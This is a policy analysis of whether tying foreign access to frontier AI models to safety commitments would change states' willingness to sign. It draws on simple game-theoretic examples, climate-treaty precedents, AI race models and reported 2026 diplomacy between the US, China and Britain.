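# Conditional and Unconditional Foreign Access to Frontier AI Models: Effects on States' Willingness to Adopt Safety Commitments

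## What access, conditions and safety commitments mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them, so those two countries are supplier states. Most others are recipient states, whose governments, firms and citizens use foreign models. The division is not exact. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) counted companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates among those pursuing the frontier in January 2025.

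Governments have been discussing safety commitments, which are promises meant to reduce severe harm from AI. A state might agree to have models tested before release, report serious incidents, limit some kinds of training or protect models from theft. A state that accepts a given set of commitments is a signatory, and one that does not is a non-signatory. If states can use the best models without signing, a non-signatory keeps its access to them, though it may lose some goodwill or a say in how the rules develop.

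Access is unconditional when signatories and non-signatories get the same thing. Under conditional access, a state gets or keeps the models only if it accepts or observes stated commitments. The argument for conditions starts from what Dennis and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. All states may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each has some reason to ignore them, and a country with a young AI industry may stay out because it fears slowing that industry's growth. Making access depend on taking part would change these incentives. The size of the change depends partly on what the supplier provides and whether it can take it back.

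### What a supplier can take back

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. The model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The provider can monitor traffic and end access for one account or a whole country.

Providers have blocked few countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, as of January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states (Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) or in parts of Ukraine. Google did not offer Gemini in those seven states except Venezuela, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in all seven plus Libya and Myanmar. People in the rest of the world could sign up regardless of what their governments had promised about AI safety. Users can also get around country blocks with a virtual private network, which can disguise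 their location.

Some models are available only to vetted users because a developer or a government judges their skill at hacking or biology too dangerous for general release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, covers two such arrangements, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, both meant for people who find and fix weaknesses in software. Withdrawing access works the same way technically as it does for an ordinary chatbot, but the loss is different. A state cares about the access gap, which is the value to it of the restricted model minus the value of the best substitute it can get. The gap may be close to zero for everyday office work, because several companies sell similar models. It could be large for a model that finds security holes no other available model finds, especially if an adversary already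 has that model.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Dennis and colleagues mention that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. A model that has spread this far is practically impossible to recall, even if a safety problem turns up. The developer can still threaten to withhold the next version, which starts to matter as the old one ages. Giving the weights privately to one government is an in-between case, because a contract could require their return but no one could be sure that every copy had gone back.

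Chips and rented computing power differ in a similar way. A chip that a country buys sits in that country, but the owner of cloud computing power can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Engineers have proposed building controls into chips so that a supplier could check or limit their use after sale, but Dennis and colleagues say that this still needs substantial research. The location of data centres also matters. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that became policy, recipient states would depend more on machines on American soil, which are the easiest to switch off.

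A supplier can attach continuing conditions only to access it can withdraw, but the risk of withdrawal also makes that access less attractive to rely on. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals or tax office around a hosted model and then loses it may end up worse off than if it had never had it. Dennis and colleagues raise this concern about shared benefits in general, and it gives a cautious government a reason to prefer a weaker model that it can keep.

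### Who decides

For most users, the developer controls access by picking the countries it will serve, writing the terms and vetting applicants for restricted models. According to RUSI, each company does this in its own ad hoc way, and some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received.

The supplier state can overrule the developer. Export controls are laws that let a government license or forbid transfers of goods and technology to foreigners. The US government has applied them to advanced chips for years, and a regulation it proposed in January 2025 would also have put conditions on exporting advanced model weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to hosted access, ordering the suspension of all foreign nationals' use of two new Anthropic models. An executive order from the same month provides for the government to preview certain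 models before anyone else sees them. The preview is nominally voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

The EU AI Act allows the European Union's AI Office to demand documents about general-purpose models and to evaluate the models. This power does not oblige any company, or the US government, to keep a model available to Europeans.

A recipient state that wants dependable access therefore needs promises from both the company and the company's government, and either can cause the other's promise to fail. A supplier state that wants to exchange access for commitments also depends on others. Its own companies must withhold access from non-signatories, and the other supplier must not give access away without requiring commitments. China's stated policy is to give access away, at least in part. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged countries to adopt open-source AI and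 offered to help developing nations with it, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

### Four kinds of condition

The phrase "access comes with conditions" can mean at least four things. It helps to ask what would count as a breach of each.

A safety condition requires a state to do something that lowers the chance of severe harm from AI. A state breaks the condition if, for example, it allows a dangerous model to be deployed untested or hides an incident. Dennis and colleagues outline a version in which the United States offers AI benefits to countries that commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models from non-members. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers.

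An anti-diversion condition requires the recipient to keep chips, models or computing power away from a barred third party. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The owner of such a data centre breaches a rule like this by serving a barred customer, but it could comply fully and still train any model for itself without testing it. Keeping hardware from a reckless developer might well improve safety, but the condition only restricts who gets the hardware and does not govern what permitted users do with it.

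Conditions of political or commercial alignment require the recipient to side with the supplier or buy from it. Examples in Dennis and colleagues are diplomatic support on unrelated matters, exclusive use of the supplier's cloud services, and a promise not to develop competing models. The last is hard to classify because a promise to train no frontier models could be a safety commitment, since fewer developers may mean less pressure to neglect safety, or could simply protect the supplier's market share. A clause lifting the ban once the state had adequate testing would suggest a safety purpose.

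Terms of use are a contract between the provider and the user, and no government signs them. They forbid things like writing malware, and the provider enforces them by closing accounts. Researchers in signatory and non-signatory states accept the same terms, so access under ordinary terms of use still counts as unconditional.

Treating different commitments as equivalent leads to bad inferences. For example, a state's agreement to keep American chips out of Chinese hands is evidence that it values the chips, but only weak evidence that it would accept inspections of its own AI projects, which could be a much greater sacrifice.

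### What a state without a frontier developer could promise

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put four safeguards to a parliamentary committee. They are the nearest thing to an official list of what governments might agree on. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists them as human control over AI systems, with the ability to step in; transparency and incident reporting by developers; independent assessment of how companies manage risks; and public benefit. The second and third are duties for companies that build models, so a country with no such company could agree to them without changing anything.

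There are still things that such a country could promise and that would have some effect:

- It could set rules for deployment, for instance that no foreign model runs part of the electricity grid without a person who can intervene.
- It could report incidents on its territory. This is worth most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see how people use them.
- It could oversee large data centres: require operators to register, to know their customers, and to check what kind of work the machines are doing. Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal for cloud providers to classify customers' workloads in order to detect the training of high-risk models.
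- It could refuse to host unregulated training, so that a developer facing strict rules at home has one country fewer to move to.

Some states give up much more than others by making these commitments. A country with no large data centres loses nothing by refusing to host unregulated training, but one that is courting investors to build them may lose investment. The second country's commitment matters more because that country might otherwise host such training.

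A rival developer state is asked for different commitments. Those that matter from the United States or China are tests before release, limits on training and security for model weights, and each may slow that state's own companies as they compete with the other's. Such a state also has frontier models at home, so its access gap is small and the threat of exclusion has little effect. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing benefits with a competitor as a way to reassure it that its basic interests are safe, but they expect the political and security obstacles to be greater. Access is thus most likely to influence states whose commitments are useful but secondary, and it has least to offer the United States and China, whose commitments would reduce the risk most directly.

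### Where commitments stand in late 2026

No binding global treaty on frontier AI safety exists, and the United States, the largest supplier state, says it does not want one. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, for "superintelligence", is his administration's term for AI. In the same speech, which The Daily Jagran quotes at length, he said the technology was almost completely good but had some bad elements that need careful management.

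The US government has been more willing to talk to China alone. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

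Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the Shenzhen understanding, and it contains little detail. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, makes this comparison and asks whether enough human involvement would mean approving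 a whole operation or confirming each strike. It also recalls that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new element is the wider range of operations. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, KJZZ reported, but gave no details.

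None of this involves access. The Commerce Department tightened the chip limits three days before the presidents met, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. The United States is negotiating with China about risk while restricting China's computing power, and so far has not publicly offered to ease the restrictions in return for safety commitments.

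The newest proposal comes from Burnham, who wants his four safeguards to become a "Manchester Compact" at the summit of the G20 group of large economies on 27–28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the compact is still a British proposal with no binding force. It would need the approval of both the United States and China. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, adds that Britain will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and open private talks instead. As reported, the four safeguards do not make access to models conditional on signing.

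Companies have made more extensive written commitments than states have. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under an accord with the White House to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to establish minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. These are promises by firms to their own government, so other states cannot join them.

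### Declaring, joining and complying

A declaration is a public statement of intent. It needs no agreed text, but without one it is hard to show that anyone has broken it. The Shenzhen understanding is a declaration, and the American version comes from a television interview. Joining means accepting a text with stated duties, and complying means doing what the text requires. A government can sign and then ignore its duties, and one that never signs may still test models and report incidents because it thinks that prudent.

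If a supplier grants access in return for signing a safety commitment, access gives the signatory no further reason to comply once it has the models. Tying access to continued compliance is harder for the supplier, because someone has to check what the signatory does and the supplier has to be able to end access. Published weights cannot be used this way, since nobody can withdraw them after a breach. Hosted access can, provided the supplier actually cuts off states that break their commitments and leaves the others connected.

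## Why a state would sign if it already has access

A state that already has the best models may still sign a safety agreement because the commitments are a small burden or because it wants them for its own reasons. Conditional access gives it another reason to sign, which is the fear of losing the models. The strength of this reason depends on what the state would lose and how likely the loss is.

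### The joining decision

Let v be the value of the restricted model to the state, and s the value of the best substitute it could get. The commitments cost the state c, for example in inspectors' salaries and lost investment. Signing also brings a benefit b that does not depend on access, such as fewer accidents at home or goodwill abroad. The supplier cuts off a non-signatory with probability q and a signatory with probability p. A signatory can lose access even if it keeps its commitments, perhaps over an unrelated dispute with the supplier.

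A state that stays out can expect (1 − q)v + qs. A state that signs can expect (1 − p)v + ps + b − c. Signing is at least as good as staying out if

(q − p)(v − s) + b ≥ c

Here v − s is the access gap, and q − p is the supplier's selectivity, or how much more likely a non-signatory is than a signatory to lose the model. If access is unconditional, q equals p and the first term is zero, however good the model is, so only states with b ≥ c join.

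To illustrate how the parts interact, let v = 10, s = 7, c = 2 and b = 0.5. These values are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Selectivity (q − p) | Access gap (v − s) | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has free access | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Non-signatories always lose access, signatories never do | 1 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Non-signatories lose access half the time, signatories never do | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
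| Non-signatories always lose access, signatories do half the time | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Non-signatories always lose access, signatories never do, and the substitute is worth 9 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The state joins once selectivity reaches 0.5. A supplier can fall short of perfect selectivity by continuing to supply states that haven't signed or by cutting off states that have, and both kinds of failure affect the state's decision equally.

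If the substitute is worth 9, even perfect denial does not get the state to sign, because the break-even point is 8.5. A new release from a rival company could push the substitute past that point. The supplier can also ask for too much. If the substitute is worth 7 and denial is perfect, the state accepts commitments with a burden of up to 3.5, the gap of 3 plus its own benefit of 0.5. If the supplier demands commitments with a burden of 4, the state gives up the model and signs nothing.

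States do sign agreements under free access, particularly agreements that require very little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the UN climate convention. Only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. If many states signed an AI agreement, that would be weak evidence that free access does no harm, unless the agreement imposed burdensome requirements.

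A formula like this can show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects, but not whether a real state is above or below its threshold. It also treats a government as a single calculating actor, when the ministry that wants the model may not be the one that bears the burden of the commitments.

### Keeping the promise after signing

A state that has signed might still consider cheating. We can set b aside for now and take p as zero, so that an honest signatory never loses access. Cheating saves the state 2, but the state loses 3 if the supplier finds out and withdraws the model. The state therefore no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection reaches two thirds.

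That assumes the supplier acts on every breach it detects. If it acts on only four in five, the chance of detection has to be five sixths. If it acts on fewer than two in three, even certain detection is not enough.

Including b lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating, and how much depends on where b comes from. If b comes from safer systems at home, a cheater loses it immediately, so cheating saves only 1.5 and a detection rate of 50 per cent is enough. If b is goodwill, a cheater loses it only when caught, so the rate has to be about 57 per cent. Whether a supplier could reach such rates depends on the commitment. Checking that a country has a register of large data centres is fairly easy, but finding a secret training run is much harder.

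Barrett argues that a treaty must simultaneously attract participants, make them comply, and get them to change their behaviour substantially. Efforts to improve one of these tend to weaken another. If negotiators add penalties, for instance, governments may weaken the duties so that the penalties never apply. If penalties fall only on non-members, states can escape them by joining without changing what they do.

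The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, shows how a penalty can fail when a country must impose it on itself. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes in one period was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next. But the next period's limit required the country's consent, so it could hold out for a generous one or miss the target again. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the injured party imposes the penalty. After the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. As in the WTO case, a supplier can withdraw a hosted model without the cooperation of the state that broke its commitment.

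None of this carries over to the United States and China as rival developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two blocs in a race to build advanced AI. A bloc that defects restarts the race, and its temptation to defect depends on how much its head start raises its chance of winning. The agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The calculation does not include access to the other bloc's AI models.

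### Why the benefit of one's own signature is usually small

The example sets b below c because safety is a collective action problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each actor has a reason to free-ride, or leave others to carry the burden.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) estimates the size of the free-riding problem for climate change. In a simplified model where countries differ only in size, each country would choose a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its share of world output. Ten equal countries would each set a price at 10 per cent of the efficient level. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average is about 12 per cent.

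The b in the example could arise in the same way. Suppose a state's signature is worth 50 to the world and the state has 1 per cent of the world's stake in AI safety. The state gains 0.5 from signing but bears the whole burden of 2. Signing would leave it 1.5 worse off, so it stays out, and the world misses a net gain of 48.

How well this fits AI depends on the commitment. Refusing to host unregulated training protects people everywhere, so free-riding is a serious worry. But a rule that a person must be able to override the model running the electricity grid mostly protects the country that adopts it, so that country may well find b larger than c and sign without any threat.

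A state may refuse to sign because it disagrees with the rules, not because it is free-riding. *Both eyes open* (2023) discusses research by von Ingersleben-Seip, who found that countries had adopted technical standards for AI but failed to agree on ethical ones. The data appear to support the idea that countries wanted different ethical standards, not that each hoped others would do the work. For a government that disagrees with the rules, c includes accepting rules it thinks are wrong, so access would have to be valuable enough to justify a real concession.

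States might try to enforce safety commitments through reciprocity, with each keeping its promise only while the others do. Two countries can do this with tariffs, because either can retaliate against the other alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain why it is harder with a public good such as a stable climate. A country that responds to a free rider by polluting more hurts everyone, including itself and the countries that kept their word. Negotiators may therefore want to link the public good to trade, where they can punish only the free rider. Hosted access can also be targeted, since a provider can cut off one country and leave its neighbours connected.

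### What the climate club adds

Nordhaus proposes a club of this kind, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price at home and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions under four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. He then searched by computer for stable coalitions, in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

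Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When the simulation started with the countries that had binding Kyoto targets and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. With a target carbon price of $12.50 or $25, every region joined once the tariff was 2 per cent or more. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff and stay out.

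The burden of membership rises with the target, but the penalty stays the same. This creates the same kind of ceiling as in the AI example, where it is 3.5. A supplier that asks for too much may end up with less safety than one that sets a modest target, because it loses the states that would have accepted the modest target.

In one of Nordhaus's worked cases, most of the incentive to join the club comes from the tariffs a member can charge countries outside it. The target is $25, all other high-income countries are in the club, and the United States is deciding whether to join. It does better outside by $8.2 billion a year if there is no tariff, but a 4 per cent tariff makes it better off inside by $44.1 billion. Of that $52.3 billion swing, $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States charges the countries still outside, and $15.6 billion is the loss it avoids from other countries'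 tariffs.

A recipient state that signs an AI agreement would gain nothing comparable when a supplier excludes its neighbours. It would only avoid the loss from being excluded itself. In Nordhaus's case, avoiding that loss would still have been enough, with $7.4 billion to spare, but the difference suggests that his participation figures are too optimistic a guide for AI. He presents them as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage the trading system.

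Withdrawing access to a model is also more like an embargo than a tariff of a few per cent. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled the threat of an embargo with two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and the environmental damage they suffered. The embargo sometimes stabilised an agreement that would otherwise have collapsed, but with other parameter values it was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* adds that sanctions can hinder cooperation because they make it cheaper for a country to act alone.

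### Retaliation and tipping points

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders have agreed in advance not to answer the club's tariffs with their own. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this the weak point of his analysis. Countries avoid raising tariffs largely because they expect others to raise theirs in response, so a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe.

In their own model, the number of countries that join depends on three amounts: what a country saves by not contributing to the public good, what it would earn from tariffs as the club's only member, and what it would lose as the only non-member. Nobody joins if the saving is larger than both of the other amounts, and everybody joins if it is smaller than both. If a country would gain by being the only member but not by being the last to join, some join and the rest stay out. If it would gain by being the last to join but not by being the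 only member, there are two stable outcomes, with either everyone in or no one in. There is a tipping point between these outcomes, a number of members above which every outsider wants to join.

If outsiders can retaliate, only two of these outcomes remain possible. Either nobody joins, or there is a tipping point. The same is true if imposing the penalty costs the sender money, because the first member then gains nothing by punishing outsiders. Denying access to AI probably does cost the sender money.

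Recipient states may also have ways to retaliate. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States has had to coordinate its chip restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the United States cut one of them off from a frontier model, that government could become less willing to cooperate on those restrictions.

Whether an AI agreement has a tipping point depends on who controls the substitutes. If one supplier has the only good model and denies it to every non-signatory, each state faces the same choice however many others have signed. But if other states make decent substitutes and stop supplying outsiders once they join, a substitute might be worth 9 to a non-signatory when few states have joined and 7 when most have. Even if non-signatories were completely cut off from the leading model, a state would then lose 0.5 by joining early and gain 1.5 by joining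 late, so every state might wait for the others to join first.

A treaty can get around this by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had such a threshold. It also banned trade in those chemicals between members and non-members, so each country that joined gave the others more reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal for AI by Robert Trager and others, in which an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such a scheme would depend on states being able to coordinate. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concludes that states find this relatively easy,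 though they struggle with voluntary cooperation and with enforcement.

Montreal's negotiators also lowered c. Rich countries covered developing countries' compliance costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. In the AI example, paying half the cost of the commitments would cut the selectivity needed from 0.5 to about 0.17. Nordhaus is wary of payments between members, because haggling over the shares can break up a coalition. If three countries each get 100 and a majority decides, two of them can vote themselves 110 and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be overturned in the same way. A fixed scale of payments for specific costs would leave less to haggle over.

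### Would the supplier carry out the threat?

In practice, q is the state's guess about how the supplier will respond to a refusal, and the supplier may have good reasons to do nothing.

Unlike most other sanctions, which hurt both sides, tariffs benefit the country that imposes them, up to a point. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 per cent and lowers China's by 0.018 per cent. By contrast, he notes that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would probably raise energy prices in Europe. Cutting a country off from a frontier model also hurts both sides, because the supplier's companies lose paying customers and its government loses influence.

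Barrett argues that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Kyoto's rules, for example, let members suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits. If the offender sold a lot of permits, suspending it would raise the price for buyers, who would have a reason not to impose the suspension.

The Montreal Protocol threatened countries outside the treaty with a ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, which its members never had to use. Those countries had reason to believe the threat, because production could have moved to them without a ban, and members wanted to prevent that in any case.

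This suggests looking for models that the supplier would want to withhold from a careless state anyway. A model that finds unknown security holes is a plausible candidate, because if a government failed to protect its account, criminals could use the model against the supplier's own networks. Refusing access would protect the supplier as well as punish the non-signatory. If the supplier withheld an ordinary office assistant, it would lose sales without making itself safer.

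Competition makes the threat of exclusion harder to believe. According to Dennis and colleagues, Trump administration officials have stressed the importance of promoting American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. China already offers AI to developing nations, so a state that the United States excludes could turn to China instead.

Switching may not be easy for the state, though. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) observes that countries are so deeply embedded in global networks of trade, technology and finance that staying non-aligned between the United States and China has become increasingly difficult. Moving to the other supplier's models could have drawbacks well beyond the software, which would lower the substitute's value to the state.

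The strength of a threat to withdraw access also depends on the size of the American lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that states' incentives on entering an agreement may be sensitive to this gap. If the assumption is right, a state that loses American models and can use Chinese ones falls about seven months behind, which is tolerable for many purposes. The threat is then weak, because the state loses little and the supplier loses a customer to its rival. If there is no good substitute, the state loses much more, and the supplier still gives up revenue but not to a rival.

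The supplier also has less reason to carry out a threat to cut off access than to make one. It loses nothing by making the threat before the deadline. Once the state has refused to sign, carrying it out loses the supplier money and gains it nothing unless the state changes its mind or others are watching. A supplier that expects to deal with fifty more governments may accept that loss in order to be believed next time, but one dealing with a single large customer probably will not.

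### What free access can do for safety

Free access may also encourage states to sign. Dennis and colleagues suggest that wider access could strengthen support in recipient countries for the governance frameworks that leading AI states favour. Experience with the models might also increase support, since a government whose hospitals rely on a model has more reason to care whether anyone has tested it. In the example, b would have to rise from 0.5 to 2 before the state signed without any threat, which is a large increase to expect from goodwill alone. But a rise to 1.25 would still halve the selectivity needed, from 0.5 to 0.25.

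Conditions can also reduce b by causing resentment. Barrett asks who is entitled to decide what a country should do and how severely to punish it, and thinks that blunt sanctions used to enforce an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might only provoke retaliation. If resentment reduced b to zero, the necessary selectivity would rise from one half to two thirds.

Unconditional access also creates dependence, which the supplier can use later. A government that has trained its staff on one model and connected its databases to it has to pay to switch. If switching costs 1.5, the access gap widens from 3 to 4.5 and a selectivity of one third is enough. This favors giving everyone access first and attaching conditions later, but governments can anticipate that strategy. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful actors could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones, and a state that fears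 this may limit its use of the model or try to build its own. After years of unconditional access, the supplier would also lose more revenue by cutting customers off, and they would have little reason to expect it to do so.

Another argument for unconditional access is that a state that loses hosted access may switch to an open-weight model, whose users can try to remove its safeguards with no provider monitoring them. Excluding that state could increase the danger from AI even while it strengthens the state's incentive to sign.

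*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international project for safety research that would publish its safety findings for everyone. To encourage states to join, the project would license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members. There is little point in withholding the safety findings from non-members, because a non-member that uses them makes everyone a little safer.

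### When conditions do better than free access

A supplier that cares about harm, and not signatures for their own sake, has to weigh these effects against each other. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten states use hosted models, and each prevents 1 unit of harm a year by using them instead of unmonitored ones. A state that signs and keeps its commitments prevents another 3. Under free access, all ten stay on hosted models and two sign because their own b is high enough, which prevents 16 units in total. If the supplier excludes non-signatories and they all move to unmonitored models, each signatory prevents 4 units and the others none, so exclusion prevents more harm than free access only if at least five states sign.

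If the commitments are weak and prevent only 1 unit each, exclusion needs seven new signatures to be worthwhile. It therefore makes little sense to exclude states to get a vague declaration signed. But exclusion may be worthwhile even without new signatures if the model is dangerous in careless hands, because each excluded state is one fewer place where something could go wrong.

Conditions are therefore most likely to work when the model has no close substitute, the supplier would hesitate to give it to a careless state anyway, and the commitments would burden the state less than the access gap. A model for finding security holes might qualify until a rival releases an equivalent. For everyday chatbots, the threat to withhold access is weak and hard to believe, and carrying it out would mostly move users to models that nobody monitors. The supplier would probably do better to leave access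 to chatbots open and work on b and c, for example by helping governments pay for testing and incident reporting.

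## How access changes a state's reasons to build its own frontier AI

Some states could respond to a supplier's terms by building their own frontier model. For these states, access affects whether they build as well as whether they sign safety commitments. If a state does build its own model, the supplier loses most of its leverage over that state. AI may also become more dangerous for everyone, because states that race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety.

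### Why a closer race can be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this corner-cutting. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

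Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means 80 per cent.

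Sharing technology can increase the danger by narrowing the lead. But Armstrong and colleagues also list it as a way to reduce enmity, and lower enmity makes the leader more careful. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.2, enmity has to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the chance of disaster at 50 per cent. Sharing technology seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much.

Extra competitors also usually raise the risk of disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with three. This does not hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

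All the teams are in this race from the start, so the model doesn't cover a state's decision to enter.

### How catching up can draw a state in

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete for a military or political advantage from a new technology but can choose to hold back. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state knows how to build is more likely than a weaker one to win the advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. There is no risk of disaster at the top level of knowledge, which gives both states a reason to wait. Losing the race is bad, but less bad than a disaster.

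The authors compare the total risk when one state is a level behind with the risk when it has caught up. The result depends on enmity multiplied by how well the less powerful version works:

- If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of a cautious deployment, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.
- In a middle range, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys once it has caught up, so catching up raises the risk.
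- If the product is high, the laggard deploys even while it is behind, using technology that it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states catch up through their own research and cannot share anything with each other. Dennis and colleagues infer that sharing know-how could improve a lagging state's chance of winning and so encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. This follows if donated know-how has the same effect as a state's own discoveries and if enmity is moderate. Between bitter rivals, the same model could support helping the lagging state. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

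A simpler example, with invented numbers, covers only the follower's decision to enter. The leader has a strength of 10 and the follower has 4. Each state's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the prize is worth 10, and entering costs the follower 3.5. The follower has a 4 in 14 chance of winning, so its expected prize is 2.9 and it stays out. If technology sharing raises its strength to 8, its chance rises to 44 per cent and entering brings an expected net gain of 0.9 (0.44 × 10 − 3.5). The follower breaks even at a strength of about 5.4, so the leader could share a little know-how without creating a competitor.

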